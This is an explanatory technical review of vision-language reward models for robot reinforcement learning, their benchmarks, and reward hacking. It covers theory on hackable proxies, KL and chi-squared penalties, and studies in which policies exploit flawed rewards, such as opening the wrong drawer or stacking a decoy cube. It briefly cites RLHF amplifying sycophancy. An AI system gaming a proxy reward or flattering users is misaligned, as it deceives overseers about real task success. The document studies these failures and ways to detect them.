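*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks a VLM to compare images instead of scoring them. The method repeatedly picks two images from the agent's recent experience and asks the VLM to describe how well each achieves the goal. It then asks the VLM to use that description to choose the first image, the second or neither. The method discards pairs without a clear winner and trains a reward model on the rest, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for human comparisons. On seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth and straightening a rope, this worked substantially better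 than raw VLM scores or CLIP similarity. The method requires that a single image or short sequence show how good the outcome is.

Generative Value Learning (GVL), also from 2024, asks a VLM for a progress percentage for every frame of a video. Its main trick, as described in *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), is to shuffle the frames first. If the frames came in order, the model could just write rising numbers. If the shuffled frames show a door half open, shut, fully open, and shut with the handle turned, the model has to look at them to answer 60, 0, 100 and 30.

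GVL worked well only with commercial models. Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between its predicted percentages and the true order of the frames, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one. On 33 sets of robot recordings, GVL scored 0.57 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.22 and −0.02 with the open-weight models Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B. Chen and colleagues suspected that the open-weight models understood the videos but were bad at writing numbers.

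Their own method, TOPReward, therefore avoids written numbers. It shows the model the video so far, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task, and asks whether this is true. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and TOPReward takes the logarithm of the probability of "True":

$$r_t=\ln p(\text{True}\mid\text{video up to }t,\ \text{instruction})$$

To obtain a progress curve, the method repeats the question for longer and longer beginnings of the video, called prefixes, and rescales the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The example here uses invented probabilities to compare a robot's successful attempt to put a cup on a shelf with one in which it never lifts the cup.

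| Prefix | Success: probability of "True" | r | Rescaled | Failure: probability of "True" | r | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1% | −4.61 | 0 | 1% | −4.61 | 0 |
| First two thirds | 10% | −2.30 | 0.56 | 2% | −3.91 | 0.63 |
| Whole video | 60% | −0.51 | 1 | 3% | −3.51 | 1 |

After rescaling, both attempts end at 1, so the rescaled curve cannot show whether an attempt failed. Rescaling also requires the complete video, because the highest and lowest scores are unknown until the end. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled scores only to study progress within a recording, and use the original scores to compare attempts or supply rewards.

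With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward raised the rank correlation on the same 33 sets from 0.22 to 0.87. With Gemini, it scored 0.43, which was worse than GVL. Google's interface puts every question in a chat format, and a similar format cut Qwen's score on other recordings from 0.95 to 0.50. A reward this sensitive to formatting needs to be checked with every new model.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the probability of the instruction itself instead of the probability of the word "True". This worked less well, possibly because the model assigns a high probability to the word "apple" whenever an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

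On a real robot arm, the reward determined how much weight imitation learning gave each step of the demonstrations, of which there were 50 for each of six tasks. A step got 1.58 times the normal weight if the probability of "True" rose tenfold over it, and 0.63 times if the probability fell to a tenth. In ten trials per task, the policy completed 68% of subtasks on average, compared with 48% when all steps were weighted equally. As in the robot experiments with VIP, the policy learned only from recordings, and was never trained by trial and error on the reward.

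### RoboReward and artificial failures

Other groups trained VLMs specifically to give rewards. The main obstacle was a lack of failed attempts to train on, because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations.

*RoboReward* creates failures from successes by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. With a changed instruction, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Language models and VLMs write the new instructions and check every example against a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The collection also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on tasks of their choice.

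The two RoboReward models are versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 45,072 scored examples. The researchers compared 22 models on 2,831 test examples that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.89 for the same model before this training. The general models, mostly from 2025, included GPT-5 mini (0.69) and GPT-5 (0.81). Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91.

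The artificial failures explain much of the improvement. Without them, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But most of the test examples came from the same process, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that kind of failure. On the RoboArena examples, which contain real failures, the error was about the same without the artificial ones (0.80) as with them (0.81).

The more convincing evidence comes from reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, which started from an existing policy and received one reward at the end of each attempt. The figures are success rates over 20 trials.

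| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, reward models with lower error produced better policies (correlation 0.83). In the same experiments, a learned progress score was a better reward than a learned classification of success or failure, even though the robot received either one only at the end of an attempt.

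### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

A failed attempt is hard to score but easy to compare with a success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used this to train on failures that nobody had scored. Their model, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, adds up three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{comparison}}$$

The progress targets in successful recordings follow the frame numbers, as in many of the video methods. The success target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for the others. For the comparison, the model is given two recordings and has to pick the one that better fits the instruction. The worse recording may be a real failure, a video of a different task, or a successful recording played partly backwards. Both recordings are always reduced to eight frames, so the model cannot tell them apart by length.

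Liang and colleagues assembled over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. They tested their model, Robometer, on 976 new recordings from three universities and research groups that none of the compared models had trained on. One measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts that a model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Robometer scored 0.64, and the best RoboReward model scored 0.50. If there were no ties, they ranked 82% and 75% of pairs correctly.

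To see what each part of the training contributed, the researchers also tested simpler versions.

| Training | Frame order within successes | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Final reward, successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The score for frame order hardly changed, but the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones doubled. Measuring only frame order would have made the comparisons and the failures look useless.

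Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to train a real robot whose starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. Robometer supplied the rewards and determined when each attempt ended, so people only had to put the objects back. Within 45 minutes the success rate reached 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave full reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

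### What the tests measure

These papers report many scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The July 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues separates the properties that the tests measure, four of which matter most here.

| Property | Usual test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Compare scores with reference values, such as 60% complete | Errors on failures, if the test contains few of them |
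| Frame order | Check that later frames of successful videos score higher | Whether the model uses the instruction at all |
| Attention to the instruction | Pair the same video with a different instruction | Whether the score rises by the right amount at each stage |
| Usefulness for training | Train a policy and count successes | Whether the scores are accurate |

The last row needs explaining because a policy can improve with an inaccurate reward, as the door-opening robot's did in 2016. Success also depends on the starting policy and how the robot explores. Conversely, an accurate reward model may be too slow to query at every step.

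A reward curve that rises smoothly over a video is weak evidence that a model is tracking progress on the instructed task, because a model that only counts frames can produce the same curve. If the reference values are frame numbers, its predictions will even match them perfectly. A tester can expose the problem by pairing a video of a robot closing a drawer with the instruction "open the drawer". The frame-counting model produces the same curve as before, so it gives the robot full reward for doing the opposite of what was asked.

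Ordinary training data pairs each successful video with the instruction it fulfils. This encourages a model to ignore the instruction, because it can predict every label without using it. Only examples in which the video and instruction don't match make the instruction necessary, so RoboReward and Robometer both include them.

Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward in this way on 150 successful recordings. The average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, or probabilities of 19% and 0.6%. They also matched 20 videos to 20 instructions. TOPReward put 42% of the total weight on the correct pairs and Robometer put 15%, compared with 5% by chance. But in a similar test by Liang and colleagues, Robometer gave the clearest matches of all the models.

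The two groups also disagree about frame order. Chen and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 for TOPReward on their two test collections, while Liang and colleagues report about 0.4, although both used Qwen3-VL-8B. The groups used different recordings and correlation formulas, and a difference in chat format could also have had a large effect. Neither paper settles the question, so rankings of these models by their own developers should be treated with some caution.

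Zhang and colleagues add that a model should be able to detect when it can't judge progress, for instance because the gripper hides the object. A model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

### RoboStep: checking one step at a time

Two designs from November 2026 are based on the observation that progress is hard to define as a single number. In *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the VLM only detects whether the robot has completed the current step, instead of estimating overall progress.

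Before training, a large model (GPT-5.5) divides the task into steps and writes a small reward program for each. For "put the cube in the cup", the steps might be to reach the cube, grasp it, carry it to the cup and release it. During training, only the program for the current step is active. From time to time, a smaller VLM compares the latest image with the start of the attempt and a description of the completed step. If the VLM classifies the step as complete, the robot gets a one-time bonus and the next program becomes active. The policy also receives the stored number of the current step as a simple form of memory.

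Zhang, Yi and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks with different rewards.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Success signal at the end only | 8.8% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| RoboStep, VLM checks each step | 49.0% |
| RoboStep, simulator checks each step | 58.8% |
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |

The comparison is uneven because RoboStep's reward programs use the simulator's exact positions and distances, while the three visual models receive only images. The visual models' low scores are also consistent with their success on real robots, where the starting policies already succeeded occasionally. Here the policies began with random movements, which are less like anything in the models' training data.

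A test that kept the reward programs the same provides better evidence for working in steps. On a selection of the tasks, the average was 67.8% with one program active at a time and 42.8% with all active at once. The VLM's checks were also better than the simulator's rules on tasks with cloth and liquids, where it is hard to write a rule for when a fold or a pour is complete.

The robot succeeds much less often when the checking model wrongly accepts incomplete steps than when it wrongly rejects completed ones. Making the model wrongly accept 30% of incomplete steps lowered the success rate on a set of tasks from 94.0% to 21.8%, while making it wrongly reject 30% of completed steps lowered the rate to 66.0%. After a wrong rejection, the robot stays on the same step and can pass the next check, but after a wrong acceptance, it receives a bonus for something it hasn't done and starts training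 on the wrong step.

Frequent checks can lower a policy's success rate, because each check is another chance for the model to accept an incomplete step. If the model wrongly accepts an incomplete step 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 14% over three checks and 64% over twenty. On one of the three benchmarks, policies succeeded 12.7% of the time with a check every 16 time steps and 31.4% with a check every 128. On another, policies did best with a check every 16 time steps.

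### Yuheng: a demonstration as a ruler

An instruction such as "close the drawer" specifies the end of a task but not how much progress reaching the handle represents. One person might call it 20% and another 60%, and nothing in the instruction determines which value a model should output. *Yuheng* removes this ambiguity by giving the model a few keyframes from one successful demonstration, each with a progress value that the user chooses.

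For each new image, the model estimates the probability π_i that it matches keyframe i, and the predicted progress is the average of the keyframes' values p_i:

$$\hat p=\sum_i \pi_i\,p_i$$

If the keyframes stand for 0%, 25%, 70% and 100%, and the model gives the second a probability of 0.3 and the third 0.7, the predicted progress is 56.5%. In a test with the drawer, changing the middle keyframe's value from 20% to 60% moved the prediction for the same image from 20.3% to 59.9%. The demonstration can show a different body from the one being scored. With four images of a human hand putting a cucumber into a crate, the model followed the progress of both a two-fingered gripper and a five-fingered robot hand.

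Yuheng also addresses the other fault, training on elapsed time. Its 16,321 training recordings include failed and clumsy attempts, and their labels can stay level or fall. General-purpose VLMs produced these labels by first writing a fixed list of criteria for each task and then scoring the frames of every recording against it.

The researchers built a test of 1,101 recordings from 90 new tasks, with about 60% of the recordings showing failed attempts. The larger Yuheng model had an average error of 9.8 percentage points, compared with 22.9 for Robometer, which can't use keyframes. GPT-6 Astra, given the same keyframes as Yuheng, had an error of 12.0 points but was slightly better than Yuheng at judging how attempts ended. In one recording, a robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside its box. Yuheng's estimate fell from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's was 71%.

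Most of the gain seems to come from the labels. When the researchers kept the keyframes but trained on frame numbers from successful recordings instead of these labels, the error rose to 24.6 points, no better than Robometer's. People reviewed and corrected the test's reference values, but these values came from the same two-stage process as the training labels, so the test may favour Yuheng somewhat.

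Yuheng still judges each image separately, so it can't tell an opening drawer from a closing one. RoboStep's stored step number helps with cases like this. The researchers have not yet used Yuheng to train a robot, so there is no evidence on the fourth property in the table above.

### How much labelling remains

Users of VLM-based reward systems may need to write only a sentence to specify a new task. These systems differ widely in how much labelled data their developers needed beforehand.

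| System | Data labelled for rewards | Source of the labels | Input for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP reward, TOPReward | None | – | A sentence |
| RL-VLM-F | Image pairs collected during training | A VLM | A sentence |
| RoboReward | 45,072 examples | Models, and people for RoboArena | A sentence |
| Robometer | Over 1 million recordings | Mostly frame numbers and automatic comparisons | A sentence |
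| Yuheng | 16,321 recordings | VLMs | A sentence and keyframes from one demonstration |
| RoboStep | None | – | A sentence and access to the simulator's state |

None of these systems is strictly unsupervised. CLIP learned from human-written captions. For Robometer's recordings, people operated the robots, described the tasks and often noted which attempts had failed. Its developers also watched ten recordings from each source to find out when the task was finished, because operators often left the camera running afterwards.

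People now rarely score individual frames. In RL-VLM-F, Yuheng and much of RoboReward, another model does the scoring, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the labels then inherit that model's biases and errors. If the labelling model mistakes a hand in front of an object for a grasp, as the human judges did in 2017, the reward model will learn the same mistake. People checked the test examples for RoboReward and Yuheng, but not every training label.

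## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned visual reward, 2022–2026

From 2022, researchers studied in more detail what happens when a policy trains on a flawed reward. Some results are theorems about imperfect rewards in general. Others come from robots that succeeded more often after training but also failed more often in one particular way.

### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the reward an agent trains on, the proxy, with the reward its designers actually want, the true reward. They call the pair *hackable* if the two rewards rank some two policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

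$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here J is a policy's average return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

The example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The rewards are listed in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

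| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

Even the safe rows become hackable once the robot can act at random. The proxy in the first row gives 0.1 to a policy with a 10% chance of cleaning the attic and 0 to one that always cleans the kitchen, but their true rewards are 0.1 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

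The proof is easiest for a robot that can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout. Suppose both rewards agree on the best and the worst policy. The robot can achieve any expected return between theirs by varying the probability that it picks the best one instead of the worst. Now take a third policy that is as good as a 30% chance of the best policy according to the proxy, and as good as a 50% chance according to the true reward. A 40% chance of the best policy beats it on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. To avoid every such conflict, each policy must match the same probability under both rewards, so both rank all policies identically.

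Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that cannot base later actions on an earlier random choice. It also holds when only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy are considered. But for any finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. They infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values, and that learned rewards almost certainly are too.

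This warning is weaker than it sounds, because a single conflicting pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never find them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the starting policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

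### Low error and high regret

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning a true return far below that of the best possible policy. This can happen because the error is averaged over recorded data, while regret depends on the states the new policy visits.

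The door reward in the earlier example misjudges one recorded image in 1,000 because it scores an odd pose of the gripper as an open door. In an attempt of 100 steps, a robot that takes 20 steps to open the door earns 80 points. A robot that adopts the odd pose after 5 steps earns 95, but its true return is zero. Training favours the second robot, whose regret is 80 if no robot can open the door faster than the first.

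A KL penalty makes such a change expensive. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\qquad\text{with}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the weight of the penalty. Raising the odd pose from 0.1% to 95% of all images amounts to a divergence of 6.4 nats. With β at 0.5, the policy would pay 3.2 to gain 0.95 in average reward, so it does better by keeping the pose rare. But if the starting policy opens the door just as rarely, the penalty discourages that equally. It depends only on how unusual a behaviour is, not on whether the reward for it is correct.

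### Where a KL penalty is not enough

The example compares how often two policies produce each image. The usual KL penalty compares their actions instead, which is easier to compute but can miss a large change in outcomes. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the starting policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

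Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest comparing how often the policies visit each combination of state and action. They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows with the ratio of the two frequencies rather than its logarithm. For a pose that becomes 950 times as common, the logarithm is 6.9 and the chi-squared term is 949. The table gives the true reward after training. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

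| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

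The tomato task resembles the cleaning robot that shuts its eyes, because the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Both penalties prevented the collapse in every environment, but the KL penalty on actions gave essentially no improvement over the starting policy in two of the four. The penalised results somewhat overstate what the penalties would achieve in practice, because they use the best penalty weight found for each method, and finding that weight requires the true reward.

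Very large errors can defeat even a KL penalty on outcomes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and doing no better on the true reward. Suppose an outcome with a mistaken reward of 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.006 nats. Raising the probability of an outcome with a mistaken reward of a million from one in a trillion to one in a million adds the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.000013 nats.

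For lighter-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit and the error is independent of it. The catastrophic case cannot occur with a bounded reward, such as Robometer's success score (0 to 1) or RoboReward's (1 to 5). But the errors in these scores may depend on whether the task succeeds. A robot can do something that only looks like the task, and the error is then large because the task has failed.

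### A nut that never reached the peg

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and put it on a peg. At every step, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B received the images so far and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 if not. The predicted reward rose during training, but in five runs the arm never completed the task.

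A further test used clips cut from three successful demonstrations. The model wrongly accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but accepted only 0.6% of those in which the nut was on the peg. On these demonstrations, finishing the task made a reward less likely, so the policy had little incentive to finish.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training and leaves the model unchanged. It cuts a few labelled demonstrations into clips that start at the beginning and stop at different points. A second VLM receives examples of the first model's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the proposal if it improves

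$$\text{TNR}+0.01\times\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The small weight on TPR makes false positives much more costly than missed successes. It also creates a trap, because an instruction that makes the model reject everything already scores 1, and the maximum is 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run ten searches of 100 steps each and choose the best result.

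On a task where the robot puts a can in a container, the model given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and no unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007. On the nut task, it stopped accepting unfinished clips, and the share of finished clips it accepted rose to 14.9%.

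Policies trained with the new instructions did better on four simulated tasks, including the nut task, with success rates up to 40% higher than with the original instructions. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, training worked about as well as it did with a hand-written test of the gripper's position. These experiments show that better instructions help, but the policy received its reward only at the end of each attempt, so they do not repeat the nut experiment in which the model gave a reward at every step.

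The search can also find instructions that describe something other than the task. One instruction for closing a box is to check whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top, with no reference to the lid. Policies trained with different discovered instructions reached similar success rates, so meeting these conditions apparently coincided with success often enough in practice. The instruction is still a proxy, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that instructions chosen on a few demonstrations may stop working if the scene looks different during training.

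### Opening the wrong drawer

In the nut experiment, measuring true success would have revealed the problem at once. Luo and colleagues (October 2026) describe a fault that this measurement misses. In their main task, a robot in simulation must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it is already partly open. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure*.

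Luo and colleagues first trained a policy by imitation, without any learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts per run. One reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated from eight images. As a control, they used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They did five runs with each of these rewards and three with a third reward, RoboReward-8B. The table shows changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

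| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both successes and wrong-object failures. The control used the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the reward must be the cause. Three more runs with each reward confirmed the difference. A designer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training had worked. If the true reward counted only successes, this result would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

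Some attempts open both drawers and count as successes, so the figures for wrong-object failures understate the change. Regardless of outcome, the share of attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer further out rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with the control.

The same behaviour appeared when Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on a real robot arm without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

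| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The difference in success is too small to interpret. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials don't directly show that training on real images would have the same effect. However, Robometer made the same error on the real videos, giving the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average of .59, compared with .34 for successes and .10 over all trials.

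### The accuracy score that hid the fault

Luo and colleagues measured how well Robometer separated successes from failures in the starting policy's attempts at this task. They used *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 1 for a perfect model and .5 for guessing. Robometer's AUROC was .850 across all attempts, but only .539 between successes and wrong-object failures.

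The two figures are compatible because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures among the 512 attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in other ways, mostly by making little progress. The overall score is the average over both groups:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times .539+\frac{352}{424}\times .914=.850$$

The wrong-object failures make up only 17% of the failures, so even a complete inability to recognise them would barely lower the overall score.

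Robometer's fault lies in how it connects the instruction to the picture. The error is plainly visible when the wrong drawer is opened, unlike in the 2017 case of the hand in front of the camera. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at .747 compared with .602. All scores fell below .02 when the instruction was "pick up the cup". Robometer can therefore pass a test that pairs a video with an unrelated instruction but fail one that changes only which drawer the instruction names.

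Liang and colleagues had already reported wrong-object errors in RoboReward. Their method for training with Robometer ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a large set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures and 73% of the successes passed this test. Training on the reward from this method increased successes by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1 points.

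### How training reweights outcomes

A short calculation explains why both outcomes become more common. Treat each complete attempt τ as one possibility, with probability π₀(τ) under the starting policy and reward r(τ). With a KL penalty, training looks for the probabilities π(τ) that maximise

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

while adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(τ), which is r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β, must therefore be the same for every attempt. Solving for π(τ) gives

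$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Each attempt keeps its original probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Adding up the attempts in an outcome class c gives the new share of that class:

$$p_\beta(c)=\frac{p_0(c)\,M_c}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,M_k}\qquad\text{with}\qquad M_c=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\,r/\beta}\mid c\big]$$

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. For a rough calculation, we can give every attempt its class average and set β to 0.5.

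| Outcome | Starting share | Average reward | Weight e^(r/0.5) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Robometer scores successes slightly above wrong-object failures, but both score far above the attempts they replace, so both become more common. In the actual training runs, successes rose to about 27% and wrong-object failures to 25%.

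Using class averages simplifies the model, because the exact formula averages the weights, not the rewards. If 80% of the other failures scored 0 and 20% scored .9, their average reward would still be .18, but their average weight would be 2.01 instead of 1.43. Luo and colleagues used the individual scores and chose β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Some error is expected, because training also creates new behaviours, while the formula only changes how often existing ones occur.

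A stronger KL penalty slows the change without reversing it. In the simplified model, the shares are as follows.

| β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| 2 | 20.1% | 16.2% | 63.7% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.4% |
| 0.5 | 29.7% | 23.0% | 47.3% |

Consistent with this pattern, wrong-object failures in runs from a second starting policy had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints, as the policy moved further from its starting point. Policies trained on the simulator's measure ended about as far from the first starting policy as those trained on Robometer, so distance alone does not explain the difference.

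When β is large, the formula reduces to the rule that an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. This agreement increases under light training if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. They add that the size of the change depends on how often the starting model gives each kind of answer, so a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs changes little.

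Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. For the second starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of .70 and successes .63. This difference favours wrong-object failures by a factor of 1.15 when β is 0.5, but by a factor of 33 when β is 0.02. Wrong-object failures should then replace successes. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed movement patterns. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

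### A check before training

Since the rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, a designer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

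The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The labels can come from a simulator or from a person who watches the videos. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the check compares these failures with the overall average. Robometer fails, with .61 for wrong-object failures against .32 overall, and so does RoboReward, with .95 against .79.

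A second task shows why the last step includes competition. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, and training should favour whichever position earns more reward. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position. When the decoy was nearly the same red, position affected the score more than whether the cube was the correct one.

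Luo and colleagues wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on them.

| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly red in half the attempts, blue in the rest | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. The first two arrangements differ only in where each cube is placed, and the success rate rose to 88% in the second. In the third, Robometer easily distinguished the blue decoy from the target, which made the target's position the better choice overall. Because the policy applied the same behaviour to both decoys, it also stopped stacking the nearly red one.

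The second arrangement also shows how the check can mislead. Robometer gave decoy stacks from the first position an average of .52, and comparing this with the overall average of .34 would have produced a false alarm. The correct comparison was with target stacks, which averaged .73. The check therefore requires knowing which behaviours the policy trades off against each other, and Luo and colleagues needed a separate analysis of what the starting policy tended to do to find this out.

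Across both tasks, the check was right for all nine combinations of starting policy, reward and arrangement tested, and seven of the predictions were made before training.

### Putting the other drawers back

When a reward fails the check, optimising less only delays the problem, so the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues found a way to change it without labels. After each simulated attempt, they copy the simulator's state, return every object that the instruction does not name to its original position and render the images again. The robot and the middle drawer, which the instruction names, stay where they ended up. Robometer then scores the new images, in which the upper drawer has not moved, so opening that drawer adds no reward.

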